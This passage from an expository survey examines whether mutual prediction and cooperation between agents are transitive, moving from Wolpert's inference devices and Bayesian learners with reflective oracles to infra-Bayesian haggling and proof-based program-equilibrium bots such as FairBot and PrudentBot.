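Device 1 could infer device 3 if it also controlled which question device 2 answers. In Wolpert's definition, device 1 strongly infers device 2 if it can put device 2 in any of its setups and, at the same time, guarantee the right answer to either question about device 2's conclusion. Strong inference is modeled on a universal computer, which can run another computer's program on any input.

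In the eight-world chain, we can replace device 1 with one that has the same conclusion but a setup that fixes both s1 and s2. Its answer always matches device 3's when both are +1, and is always the opposite when s1 is −1 and s2 is +1. The new device 1 therefore infers device 3. In the dinner example, this corresponds to A choosing B's envelope.

Theorem 2 shows that this works in general. If device 1 strongly infers device 2, it can infer everything that device 2 infers by putting device 2 in the setup that answers the question and copying the answer. For the same reason, strong inference is transitive. But the link from A to B has to be strong. If A infers B only weakly, a strong link from B to C doesn't help, because A still can't determine which question B is answering.

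*Physical limits of inference* also considers a version in which A leaves B's setup alone and still gets B's answer right, whatever that setup is. The original device 1 meets this condition, yet it cannot infer device 3. Wolpert turns the condition into strong inference by counting B's setup as part of A's. For example, we can test whether one weather computer emulates another by configuring the second with some meteorological conditions and checking whether the first infers its forecast. If it does, and we count those conditions as part of the first computer's setup, the first computer strongly infers the second. Mathematically, it doesn't matter whether A chose B's question or was told it.

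A can need more effort to predict C through B than B needs to predict C. Wolpert measures effort by how far each setup narrows down the possible worlds, added up over all the questions about a quantity. Each setup of device 2 leaves half of the eight worlds, which counts as one bit if the worlds are equally likely, so its two questions about device 3 take two bits. Each setup of the new device 1 leaves a quarter of the worlds, so the same two questions take four bits. Wolpert proves an upper limit on the extra effort, and this example reaches it. A may also have an easier way to predict C without B, and Wolpert constructs a case in which this takes A far less effort than B needs.

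### The price of strong inference

No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not they are distinguishable. If they could, device 2 would have a setup that guarantees that the two devices' answers differ, and device 1 could force device 2 into that setup while guaranteeing that their answers match, which is a contradiction. Rings of any length, in which each device strongly infers the next, are also impossible because strong inference is transitive, so two devices in the ring would strongly infer each other.

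The restriction is stronger than this theorem states. If A strongly infers B, then A can infer everything that B can infer. If B could infer A even weakly, A could then infer itself, which is impossible. So if A strongly infers B, B can't make guaranteed predictions of A's conclusions.

Two distinguishable devices also cannot both strongly infer a third, since they could force different setups on it at the same time. Strong inference therefore produces hierarchies, and at most one device in any universe can strongly infer all the others. Wolpert jokingly told Plus, a mathematics magazine, that there cannot be two gods who both observe everything perfectly. Even a device that can strongly infer all the others may be able to do so only one at a time.

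Two devices also cannot each ask about both the other's question and the other's answer. If B has ten possible questions, each with two possible answers, A needs a separate question for each of the twenty combinations. For B to do the same to A, B would need at least forty questions, but it has only ten. *Physical limits of inference* proves that no two devices with a finite number of questions can do this to each other.

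### When answers are only probably right

Wolpert extended the theory to devices that can make mistakes. For each question, we take the setup under which the device does best and give the device a score of 2p − 1, where p is the probability that it is right. It scores 1 if it is always right and 0 if it is right half the time. The device's accuracy is its average score over all the questions, so a device that is right 99% of the time on each question has an accuracy of 0.98.

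Once mistakes are possible, Theorem 1 places almost no limit on mutual prediction. In one example from a family Wolpert gives, two devices both have their usual setups in 94% of cases, and their answers then always match. The three other combinations of setups occur in 2% of cases each, and the answers then always differ. Each device infers the other with an accuracy of about 0.98. The devices are still distinguishable, because every combination of setups can occur.

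A stronger limit applies if the setups are statistically independent. If each device also has two equally likely setups, the product of their accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. For example, both can have an accuracy of 1/2 if each is always right on one question and right half the time on the other. The same calculation implies that the two accuracies cannot add up to more than 1, so if the first device predicts the second perfectly, the second can predict the first no better than chance.

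Both devices can still be accurate when their setups are independent. If each device independently has its usual setup 90% of the time, and their answers match only when both have their usual setups, each has an accuracy of 0.9. For both accuracies to be close to 1, both devices must keep their usual setups almost all the time. If one device uses its two setups equally often, the two accuracies add up to at most 1.5, even if the other device almost never changes its setup.

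Strong inference is also a weaker repair when devices make mistakes. In another of Wolpert's examples, A strongly infers B, and B's accuracy about some quantity is arbitrarily close to 1, but A's accuracy about the same quantity is zero. Strong inference requires only that A has some setup that reproduces B's answers, and A may have that setup only in rare worlds where B does no better than a coin toss. For instance, B might forecast well on ordinary days, while A can reproduce B's forecasts only during rare storms, when B is guessing. The earlier rule that error rates at most add up along a chain doesn't apply here, because it requires A to copy B in the situations where B's accuracy was measured.

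### How much the definitions prove

Wolpert deliberately made the definitions undemanding. A device does not need to understand its question or finish before the event it predicts, and an accidentally correct answer still counts. Wolpert argues that extra requirements would only make inference harder, so whatever is impossible under these definitions is also impossible under stricter ones.

This defence works for Theorem 1, but a non-transitive chain also needs two links that hold, and lenient definitions of inference make those links easier to claim. A notebook of C's past moves might count as inferring C's next move if we define its "answer" as whatever a skilled analyst would conclude from reading it. A device can also count as inferring the colour of the sky by only ruling colours out, without being able to name the right one.

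The 2017 restatement addresses the problem of ruling values out by defining "physical knowledge" as weak inference with an added condition. A device knows that the sky is blue in a given set of worlds only if, in those worlds, it can answer yes when asked whether the sky is blue and no when asked about any other colour. Both links in the eight-world chain meet this condition. When device 3 concludes +1, for example, device 2 answers yes if asked whether device 3's answer is yes, and no if asked whether it is no. But device 1 still cannot infer device 3, so it cannot know device 3's conclusion, and physical knowledge is therefore not transitive.

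Many formal theories of knowledge imply that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Anyone who learned the product of two huge prime numbers would therefore know the two primes. Physical knowledge need not include all its logical consequences. A thermometer may reliably indicate whether the temperature is exactly ten degrees but be unable to indicate whether it is above freezing. When it indicates ten degrees, a person can work out that it is not freezing, but the thermometer has no setup that correctly indicates whether it is above freezing in every world. Similarly, what A knows about B may imply something about C that A does not know.

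A more serious objection is that few real predictions are guaranteed to be correct. Weak inference fails if there is an exception in even one possible world, and the probabilistic results show how much can change when exceptions are merely rare. The theory also contains no payoffs, so it cannot represent an agent's reasons for being predictable or for misleading others. The theory does not rule out cooperation based on mutual prediction. The contradiction in Theorem 1 requires one device to match the other's answer while the other gives the opposite of the first's, so two agents who only ever ask whether the other will cooperate can both correctly answer yes.

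Finally, the theory doesn't describe learning, because a device cannot improve with experience. Meulemans and colleagues study Bayesian agents that treat themselves as part of the environment they are learning about, and conclude that these agents predict one another consistently if their priors contain a grain of truth. This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which applies only to guaranteed predictions.

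## Bayesian learners and the groups within which they can learn each other

Unlike Wolpert's devices, a Bayesian learner can make mistakes and still come to predict another agent, as long as its prior contains a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the agent's actual policy positive probability. Whether A → B holds therefore depends mostly on which policies A considers possible, and transitivity can fail when A's hypothesis class omits a policy that B's includes. It is harder to say whether several learners' hypothesis classes can all include one another's policies, because each learner's policy depends on what it believes about the others.

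### How much a learner can get wrong

A common score for a forecast is its log loss, log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the learner gave to the action that the other agent then took. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, 1/4 gives two bits, and 1 gives zero. Meulemans and colleagues use the standard result that if the other agent's true policy is deterministic and the learner's prior gives it a weight of w, the total loss never exceeds log₂(1/w) bits, however long the two interact.

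The proof starts by multiplying the probabilities that the learner assigned to each action in turn, which gives the probability that its mixture of policies assigned to the whole record. The true policy has weight w in that mixture and assigned the record a probability of 1, so the product is at least w. Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum of losses, which is therefore at most log(1/w).

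In the example of repeating patterns, B gave each of its ten patterns a weight of 1/10. It gave C's first three choices probabilities of 1/2, 2/5 and 1/2, which multiply to 1/10. B lost 1 + 1.32 + 1 = 3.32 bits, or log₂ 10, and lost nothing after that. A weight of one in a million still limits the total to 19.9 bits, so the learner can give the actual action a probability of one half or less in at most 19 rounds. If the other agent randomises, the loss is only how much worse the learner predicts than someone who knows the true odds, and the limit applies on average.

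The limit does not restrict when the mistakes happen. If C's policy is to cooperate for a million rounds and then defect, B may predict C almost perfectly for a million rounds and then be badly wrong in the next. The limit also covers only what actually happens, so B can remain wrong about how C would respond to a move that B never makes.

Giving the true policy a positive weight is sufficient for learning but not always necessary. The forecaster that estimated the chance of L as (number of Ls + 1) ÷ (number of rounds + 2) behaves like a Bayesian who thinks the other agent tosses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. That prior gives "always L" a weight of zero, yet the forecasts for an agent that always chooses L still approach certainty. But the total loss after n rounds is log₂(n + 1), which grows without limit and reaches ten bits after 1,023 rounds.

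### Why learning does not pass along a chain

If B's policy is in A's class and C's policy is in B's class, then A → B and B → C, but C's policy may still be missing from A's class, as it was with the repeating patterns. If A's class had included everything in B's class, A could have learned C's pattern too.

A more sophisticated class does not always include a simpler one. Suppose B considers only fixed patterns, while A considers only learners that adjust to what others do. A can learn to predict B, because B is such a learner, and B can learn to predict C, which repeats L, L, R whatever anyone else does. But A may never learn to predict C, because A's class may contain no learner that would produce C's pattern.

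Learners also tend to be more complicated than the policies they can learn. B must track ten patterns, update their probabilities and choose a reply, and none of the ten patterns does anything like that, so B's own policy is not in its class. A could add B's policy to its class, but A's own policy would then be more complicated still, and B could not learn A. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes this as typical and notes that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. The agents can then be ranked so that each can learn those below it but not those above.

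Learners can all learn each other if they share a class of policies that includes their own. The grain of truth problem is to find a reasonably large class with this property.

### What happens when players can learn each other

The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 why such a class would matter. Their theorem concerns a game that the same players repeat for ever. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) restate its conditions in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*:

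- Every player sees all the moves and knows their own payoffs.
- Every player chooses the policy that is best given their beliefs about the others.
- Every player's prior contains a grain of truth.

The players then learn to predict one another, and their play comes as close as we like to a Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no player can gain by switching alone. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues point out that they also don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

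The theorem does not guarantee cooperation. Leike and colleagues illustrate this with a small class of policies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One policy cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for ever. The others do the same, but each also starts defecting in a fixed round even if nobody has defected before. After any defection, every policy in the class defects for ever, so the best reply is to do the same. Before that, a player only has to choose when, if ever, to start defecting, and every choice gives a policy in the class. The class therefore contains the best reply to any belief about which of its policies the other player follows. Two such players either cooperate for ever or both defect for ever from some round on.

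Their beliefs determine which of these happens. Take the earlier payoffs, with 1 for joint cooperation and 1.5 for defecting alone, and suppose each round counts 10% less than the one before. Consider a player who is sure the other will cooperate in this round but thinks the other will start defecting in the next round with probability p. Defecting now earns 1.5 in total. Cooperating now and defecting in the next round earns 1 + 0.9 × 1.5 × (1 − p) on average, which is more than 1.5 if p is below about 63%.

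Leike and colleagues note that adding tit-for-tat is enough to break this class, because the best reply may then lie outside it. For example, a player who has defected once and now faces retaliation from tit-for-tat does best to keep cooperating until the retaliation stops. But tit-for-tat would retaliate in turn, and the original policies would never cooperate again.

Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing reply doesn't necessarily help. If we add player 1's best reply to the class that player 2 considers, player 2's beliefs change, and player 2's best reply may change too. That new reply may be missing from the class that player 1 considers, and adding it there may change player 1's best reply again, and so on. We need a class that is already large enough to contain the best replies to beliefs about its own members.

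### Why matching pennies makes this hard

In matching pennies, two players each choose one side of a penny. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Suppose both players choose deterministically and each has learned to predict the other. Both would then win every round, which is impossible. Wolpert's theorem about two distinguishable devices rests on the same conflict.

John Nachbar turned this conflict into a general obstacle in papers from 1997 and 2005. According to Wyeth and colleagues, Nachbar showed that in games such as matching pennies, no class of policies can meet four conditions at once:

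- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The class also contains simple variants of its policies, such as the same policy with the two actions swapped.
- For every policy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic policy that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the class.

The result does not apply to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is why the small class of policies above could work. The result requires that no player has an action at least as good as the alternatives whatever the others do, but in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always better.

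Players can avoid the conflict in matching pennies by randomising, since each can then learn the other's odds without being able to exploit them. But Dean Foster and Peyton Young found in 2001 that rational players may have no reason to randomise. A player who maximises expected payoffs randomises only if both actions seem exactly equally good. Suppose the player who wants a match earns 1.001 for matching on heads and 1 for matching on tails. The actions then seem equally good only if this player believes the other will choose heads with a probability of exactly 1/2.001, or about 49.975%. If we change the payoffs by small random amounts, the chance that the players' beliefs ever produce an exact tie is zero. The players therefore don't randomise, so they fail to predict each other.

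### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues solved the grain of truth problem with reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano had introduced in 2015. An oracle is a theoretical device that answers questions for computer programs. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program output 1 with a probability greater than p?", where the program may also consult the oracle. It answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can give either answer and may choose at random.

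This last rule deals with players who do the opposite of what a forecaster predicts. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it is more likely to choose L than R, then chooses R if the answer is yes and L if it is no. No fixed answer would be right, as with the goalkeeper's forecast of the striker. The oracle therefore answers yes half the time, so the program chooses L half the time. Neither answer is wrong, because the two choices are equally likely. Any learner with access to the same oracle can correctly assign L a probability of 50%.

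The class consists of every policy that a program can carry out if it can toss coins and consult the oracle. Some programs run forever without choosing an action, and for these the oracle fills in the missing probabilities consistently. The class includes every policy that an ordinary computer can carry out, as well as the best replies of Bayesian learners who use the class.

A learner's forecasts are also in the class, because a learner forecasts with a weighted mixture of all the policies, and a program with the oracle can compute such a mixture.

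The oracle can also find the best action. Suppose an action α is worth 0.7 to the learner and an action β is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. We can write a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.65 and ask the oracle whether that probability is above one half. The answer is yes exactly when α is better. If the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random, but then it doesn't matter which action the learner takes.

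Every learner with this oracle can therefore learn every other, as long as its prior gives some weight to every policy in the class. Prediction is transitive within such a group, because A can learn C directly, without relying on B.

The class escapes Nachbar's result because it does not meet the condition about deterministic policies. We can list all the programs and define a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so in some round it takes an action that the new policy never takes in that round. Foster and Young's argument does not apply either, because it needs payoffs that can change by any real number, which the class does not allow. The oracle also influences the players' exact beliefs, so it can make two actions equally good.

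### What players must know about the game

Players who learn to predict each other can still respond poorly if they don't know the rules of the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two learners play matching pennies without knowing it. Player 1 wants a match and repeats α, α, β, while player 2 wants a mismatch and always chooses α. Player 1 wins two-thirds of the rounds and player 2 wins one-third. Either could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but each has a prior that assigns very high probability to never earning anything again if it departs from its routine. Both therefore keep to their routines and never find out that this belief is wrong.

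Thompson sampling avoids this trap. From time to time, the learner picks a hypothesis at random, with the odds given by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. This makes it try actions it would otherwise avoid. Leike and colleagues show that if all the agents do this, then in any game a computer can simulate, the probability that each agent's policy is close to a best reply approaches 1.

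Wyeth and colleagues argue that Leike and colleagues had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the game is known and the players use ordinary Bayesian reasoning. To fill this gap, they construct a suitable prior and prove that play approaches a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing each side about half the time. They also extend the theory to games with more than two actions and to players with different sets of actions.

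No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues proved that a program can approximate some of these oracles, giving answers that get closer and closer to the correct ones. This result shows that mutual learning is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a practical method, because we can never tell how close the program's answers are.

### Learners that also predict themselves

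In most of this theory, a learner predicts the other agents and then chooses its own action separately. The embedded agents that Meulemans and colleagues study also predict their own actions. Each of their hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself, so the agent's own choices can be evidence about the others. With a reflective oracle, the class of universes includes those that contain such agents, and the agents can learn to predict themselves and each other.

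This helps most if the agents are similar. Suppose two agents both follow a policy with a prior weight of 1/1,000. A learner that treats the agents as unrelated gives this combination a weight of 1/1,000,000, so its total loss, including mistakes about its own actions, is at most 19.9 bits. A learner that gives a 10% chance to the other agent being a copy of itself gives the combination a weight of about 1/10,000, which lowers the limit to 13.3 bits. If the agents instead follow different policies that each have a weight of 1/1,000, the second learner's limit is only 0.15 bits higher than the first's. Meulemans and colleagues caution that these are upper limits and that the actual losses may not differ. However, they prove that, averaged over the prior, a learner that allows for similarity does at least as well as one that ignores it.

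Allowing for similarity can also lead to cooperation. In one of their examples, two identical agents repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The agents care only about the current round and don't know that they are identical. If the other agent is a copy, it will make the same choice, so cooperating earns 2 instead of 1. If the other agent is unrelated, cooperating earns 1 less than defecting, whatever the other agent does. An agent therefore cooperates once it thinks the other is more likely than not to be a copy.

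Suppose, for example, that each agent initially gives a 10% chance to the other being a copy and a 90% chance to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same prior. Suppose also that, for the first few rounds, each round of defection halves the share of policies that fit the record. Two independent policies must each fit the record, but a copy fits whenever the original does, so each round of joint defection doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy.

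| Rounds of joint defection so far | Probability that the other agent is a copy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 64% |

The agents defect for four rounds and cooperate from the fifth round on. This result depends on the prior. If "always defect" had a weight of 20%, the share of policies that fit the record could never fall below 20%, so the probability of a copy would never exceed 36% and the agents would defect forever. They learn to predict each other in both cases, so prediction alone doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

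The argument for cooperating relies on an agent's own choice being evidence about what the other agent will choose. Under causal decision theory, this evidence is no reason to cooperate, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so an agent should defect even against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues adopt the evidential view partly because it makes new forms of cooperation possible.

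Cooperation based on similarity may also not be transitive. If A and C are both exact copies of B, they are exact copies of each other. But agents can also be similar because their programs share some parts, and B might share one part with A and a different part with C. A and B could then each treat their own choice as evidence about the other's, and so could B and C, but A and C could not. Meulemans and colleagues don't discuss such cases, but their account of similarity implies that they are possible.

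### Separate types or overlapping groups

Learners with reflective oracles are guaranteed to learn each other only if they use the same oracle. Many such oracles exist, and they differ in how they break ties and fill in missing probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same one, although they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

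Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of agents, considers this an example of a more general possibility that agents inevitably fall into types, with strong guarantees only for interactions within a type. Kosoy compares the types to languages and calls this possibility Linguistica. It is one of five "worlds" that describe what a general theory of interacting agents might look like.

| World | What the theory would look like |
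|---|---|
| Nihiland | There is no coherent theory even of a single agent. |
| Discordia | There is a coherent theory of single agents but not of several agents together. |
| Linguistica | There is a theory of several agents, but its strong guarantees hold only within a type. |
| Economica | One theory covers all agents, but some of its principles make sense only for agents that interact with others. |
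| Harmonia | One theory covers all agents, and it follows entirely from principles for a single agent. |

Nobody has proved which world we live in, but Kosoy considers Nihiland and Discordia unlikely and the other three plausible. In Discordia, no principle of rationality would rule out coordination failures, so they would probably be common even among very capable agents. In Harmonia, any sufficiently rational agents could rely on strong guarantees when they met.

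If every agent belongs to exactly one type, the types do not overlap, and strong guarantees are transitive. But the groups within which agents can predict each other may overlap. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every policy an ordinary computer can run belongs to the class of every reflective oracle. We can build a chain from this result, although this construction is our inference and does not appear in the paper.

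Suppose A uses one reflective oracle and C uses another. B can consult both oracles when it makes forecasts, but it always plays tit-for-tat. Each pair plays its own repeated game. A and C can both learn B's policy, because tit-for-tat needs no oracle. B can learn both A and C, because B's class can include the policies that use either oracle. The agents therefore form two overlapping groups, {A, B} and {B, C}, whose members can predict each other, but there is no guarantee that A and C can predict each other.

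This works because B does not act on its forecasts. If B chose the best reply to what it expected, its policy could depend on both oracles and might then lie outside the classes of both A and C. B could still predict A and C, but they might no longer be able to predict B. A and C might also learn each other anyway. For example, if C settled on a simple routine, A could learn it.

Groups could also overlap if guarantees weaken gradually as agents become less alike. Kosoy allows for worlds on the border between Linguistica and Economica, where agents of different types have guarantees of medium strength. Suppose types lie along a line, and two agents can cooperate reliably only if their types are at most one step apart. An agent at position 1 can then cooperate reliably with agents at 0 and 2, but those two cannot cooperate reliably with each other. This is again an inference, and it assumes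 we can measure how different two types are. Kosoy leaves open whether any useful notion of slightly different types exists.

### Haggling without a grain of truth

Another approach, infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy helped develop, drops the requirement that an agent's hypotheses include the exact policies of the others. A hypothesis can instead describe only some aspects of what they do. For example, it might be that the other player will cooperate in every even round, with not even probabilities assigned to the odd rounds. An agent can then make useful, correct predictions without being able to predict everything.

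Kosoy and a collaborator have proposed infra-Bayesian haggling, an algorithm that uses such hypotheses in repeated games. Each agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the others. For each one, it works out the highest average payoff it could secure if the hypothesis were true, assuming the worst about anything the hypothesis leaves open. The agent acts on the hypothesis with the highest such payoff. If the others do something that this hypothesis rules out, the agent discards it and moves on to the next best one. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen, which no observation can rule out.

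In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent begins with ambitious hypotheses under which it can defect while the other keeps cooperating. These soon prove false, and the agents gradually lower their demands, as people do when haggling over a price. If they do so at similar rates, both may arrive at hypotheses under which joint cooperation is the best they can get. If one agent lowers its demands much faster than the other, it can get a worse deal, or both may end up defecting.

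For the agents to settle on cooperation, they must try it at the same time. The algorithm's developers suggest that "password" hypotheses could help. Under such a hypothesis, the others will cooperate once the agent has played a certain sequence of moves, as long as the agent then cooperates too. If two agents each have enough of these hypotheses, with passwords of varying lengths, they may eventually finish their passwords at the same time and find that both hypotheses hold.

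Only part of this has been proved. If some hypothesis on an agent's list is true, a sufficiently patient agent's average payoff will be almost as high as that hypothesis predicts, or higher. This is because the list is finite and each false hypothesis can reduce the agent's total payoff by only a limited amount before the agent discards it. The proof requires that the agent can always return to the starting position of each hypothesis, which excludes opponents that punish a single defection forever. It also doesn't cover hypotheses that include probabilities.

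The claims about where haggling leads are informal. For two players, the conjecture is that play settles into a repeating cycle with one of two results. Either the outcome is close to efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse, or one player gets only what they could have secured against any opponent, while the other makes the best reply. Kosoy has acknowledged that the argument doesn't yet amount to a precise conjecture.

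With three players, haggling can be inefficient even if the argument is right, because two players can settle on a deal that leaves the third out. In one example, three players divide a cake, and each names another player as a partner. If two players name each other, they get 5/12 of the cake each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise, each player gets a third. All three begin by demanding 5/12, and eventually two of them name each other and stick to it. If every player is equally likely to be left out, each gets 2/3 × 5/12 = 5/18 of the cake on average. This is less than the third each would get if A named B, B named C and C named A.

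In another example, the players end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them. Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if Alice and Bob ask for 3 and Charlie asks for 1, or if Alice and Bob ask for 1 and Charlie asks for 3. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing, whatever Charlie asks for. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The players all start by asking for 3 and lower their demands at about the same rate. Alice and Bob therefore reach 2 before Charlie has come down to 1, and then have no reason to change. The payoffs stay at 2, 2 and 0, although 3, 3 and 1 was available. Alice and Bob can settle on this outcome without predicting Charlie, because nothing Charlie does affects what they get.

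## Agents that read each other's source code

The learners in the previous section have to infer one another's policies from behaviour. Agents that can read each other's programs can see those policies from the start, even in a single-round game, so too little evidence or an unsuitable prior no longer prevents them from predicting each other. But even when A and B cooperate with each other, and B and C do too, A and C may not. A may be unable to work out what C's program will do, or may know exactly what C will do and still defect.

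### Program equilibrium

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, imagine two charitable funds that each have $10,000 to spend. Each fund values a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. If both funds fight global warming, each gains 40,000 units, and if both clean streets, each gains 30,000. A fund that cleans streets while the other fights global warming gains 50,000 and leaves the other with 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean streets.

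Suppose instead that each fund submits a program that reads the other fund's program and then decides how to spend the money. The two programs form a program equilibrium if neither fund could gain by changing only its own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Such games were purely theoretical for a long time, but as *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) points out, language models can now write the programs, so researchers can also study the games by experiment.

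CliqueBot, as Barasz and colleagues call it, is the simplest program that sustains cooperation. It cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. If both funds submit it, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to any other program, because the other fund's program would then defect.

Having the same code is an equivalence relation, so CliqueBots split into separate groups, and cooperation within each group is transitive. But trivial differences can put two agents in different groups. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld says that people who write the program independently may find that their versions defect against each other because one contains an extra space.

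Programs that compare code can also sustain very unequal outcomes. With the payoffs from the caps example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, so that the first earns 0.4 on average and the second 1.2. Each program defects against anything but the agreed partner, so the first player would earn at most 0 by switching to another program. Tennenholtz proved that such programs can sustain any payoffs the players can achieve by acting independently, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if all the others tried to punish them.

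### How two FairBots come to cooperate

Barasz and colleagues wanted agents that respond to what a program does, not how it is written. Their FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Programs can be encoded as numbers, so PA can prove statements about what programs do. In the original theory, FairBot can search proofs of any length.

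FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, no agent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with an agent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, but it is harder to see why. Each seems to be waiting for a proof about the other, so we might expect both searches to fail and both agents to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two agents would do. All of them either expected defection at first or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

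The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA can prove P itself. Writing □P for "PA can prove P" and ⊢ for "PA proves that", this becomes:

If ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P.

PA can prove that any proof of P would be correct (□P → P) only if it can prove P itself. If it could prove □P → P for a false statement such as 0 = 1, the theorem implies that it could also prove 0 = 1. So PA cannot prove □P → P for every P, even though its proofs are reliable.

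For the two FairBots, let F be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and G the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. PA can prove each of the following steps:

1. □G → F, because FairBot 1 cooperates if there is a proof of G. Likewise, □F → G.
2. (□F and □G) → (F and G), which combines the two parts of step 1.
3. □(F and G) → (□F and □G), because a proof that both cooperate also proves that each does.
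4. □(F and G) → (F and G), from steps 2 and 3.
5. F and G, by Löb's theorem, with "F and G" in the place of P.

Each FairBot finds this proof and cooperates. The argument doesn't assume that the two programs have the same code, so it also works if they are written in different programming languages. It works for some pairs that use different axioms too, if they have enough of the relevant theorems in common.

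FairBots cooperate because they search for proofs of cooperation, not because cooperation is the better outcome. If two agents instead each defect when they can prove that the other will defect, and cooperate otherwise, the same five steps show that both defect.

### When A predicts C and defects anyway

FairBot earns 1 against CooperateBot, although it could earn 1.5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with PrudentBot and would defect against DefectBot.

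PrudentBot looks for its second proof in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because there is no proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. Showing that no such proof exists depends on PA being consistent, which PA cannot prove about itself.

The table shows how the agent named in each row treats the agent named in each column.

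| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| DefectBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| CliqueBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

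PrudentBot and FairBot cooperate with each other, and so do FairBot and CooperateBot, but PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. Mutual cooperation among these three agents is a tolerance relation with two overlapping groups that share FairBot.

No prediction fails in this chain. PrudentBot can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate with it, just as it can prove that FairBot will. It defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot would also cooperate with DefectBot. The defection results from PrudentBot's policy, so better information or a faster computer would not change that.

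An agent can produce this gap only if it takes third parties into account. Barasz and colleagues define modal agents as agents whose moves depend only on which statements about their opponent's moves are provable. A modal agent has rank 0 if those statements concern only how the opponent plays against the agent itself. FairBot has rank 0, but PrudentBot does not, because it also checks what is provable about how the opponent plays against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that any rank-0 agent that provably cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot.

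To see why, suppose X is such an agent. FairBot finds the proof that X will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates with X, and PA can prove that it does. PA can also prove that CooperateBot cooperates with X. X's rule depends only on how its opponent treats X, so X makes the same move against both.

Whether it is wise to exploit CooperateBot is debatable. Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting it with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold can stay at home or go out and infect their friends. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. We can describe this as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to cooperate in return by going out.

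Oesterheld tells Filan that whether to defect against CooperateBot depends on where the opponent comes from. A strategic player might choose at random from a series of programs. The first is CooperateBot, the second cooperates only with agents that cooperate with CooperateBot, and each later program checks how the opponent treats the one before it. Anyone who defects against CooperateBot would then lose the second program's cooperation.

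It is also hard to say which modal agent is best overall. If two modal agents treat even one other modal agent differently, there is a third that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. TrollBot, for example, cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot.

### When the search for a proof is limited

A real program can't search proofs of every length. Critch studies FairBots that only consider proofs below a certain number of characters. If the limit is too low, FairBot defects even against CooperateBot, because even the short proof that CooperateBot will cooperate exceeds the limit.

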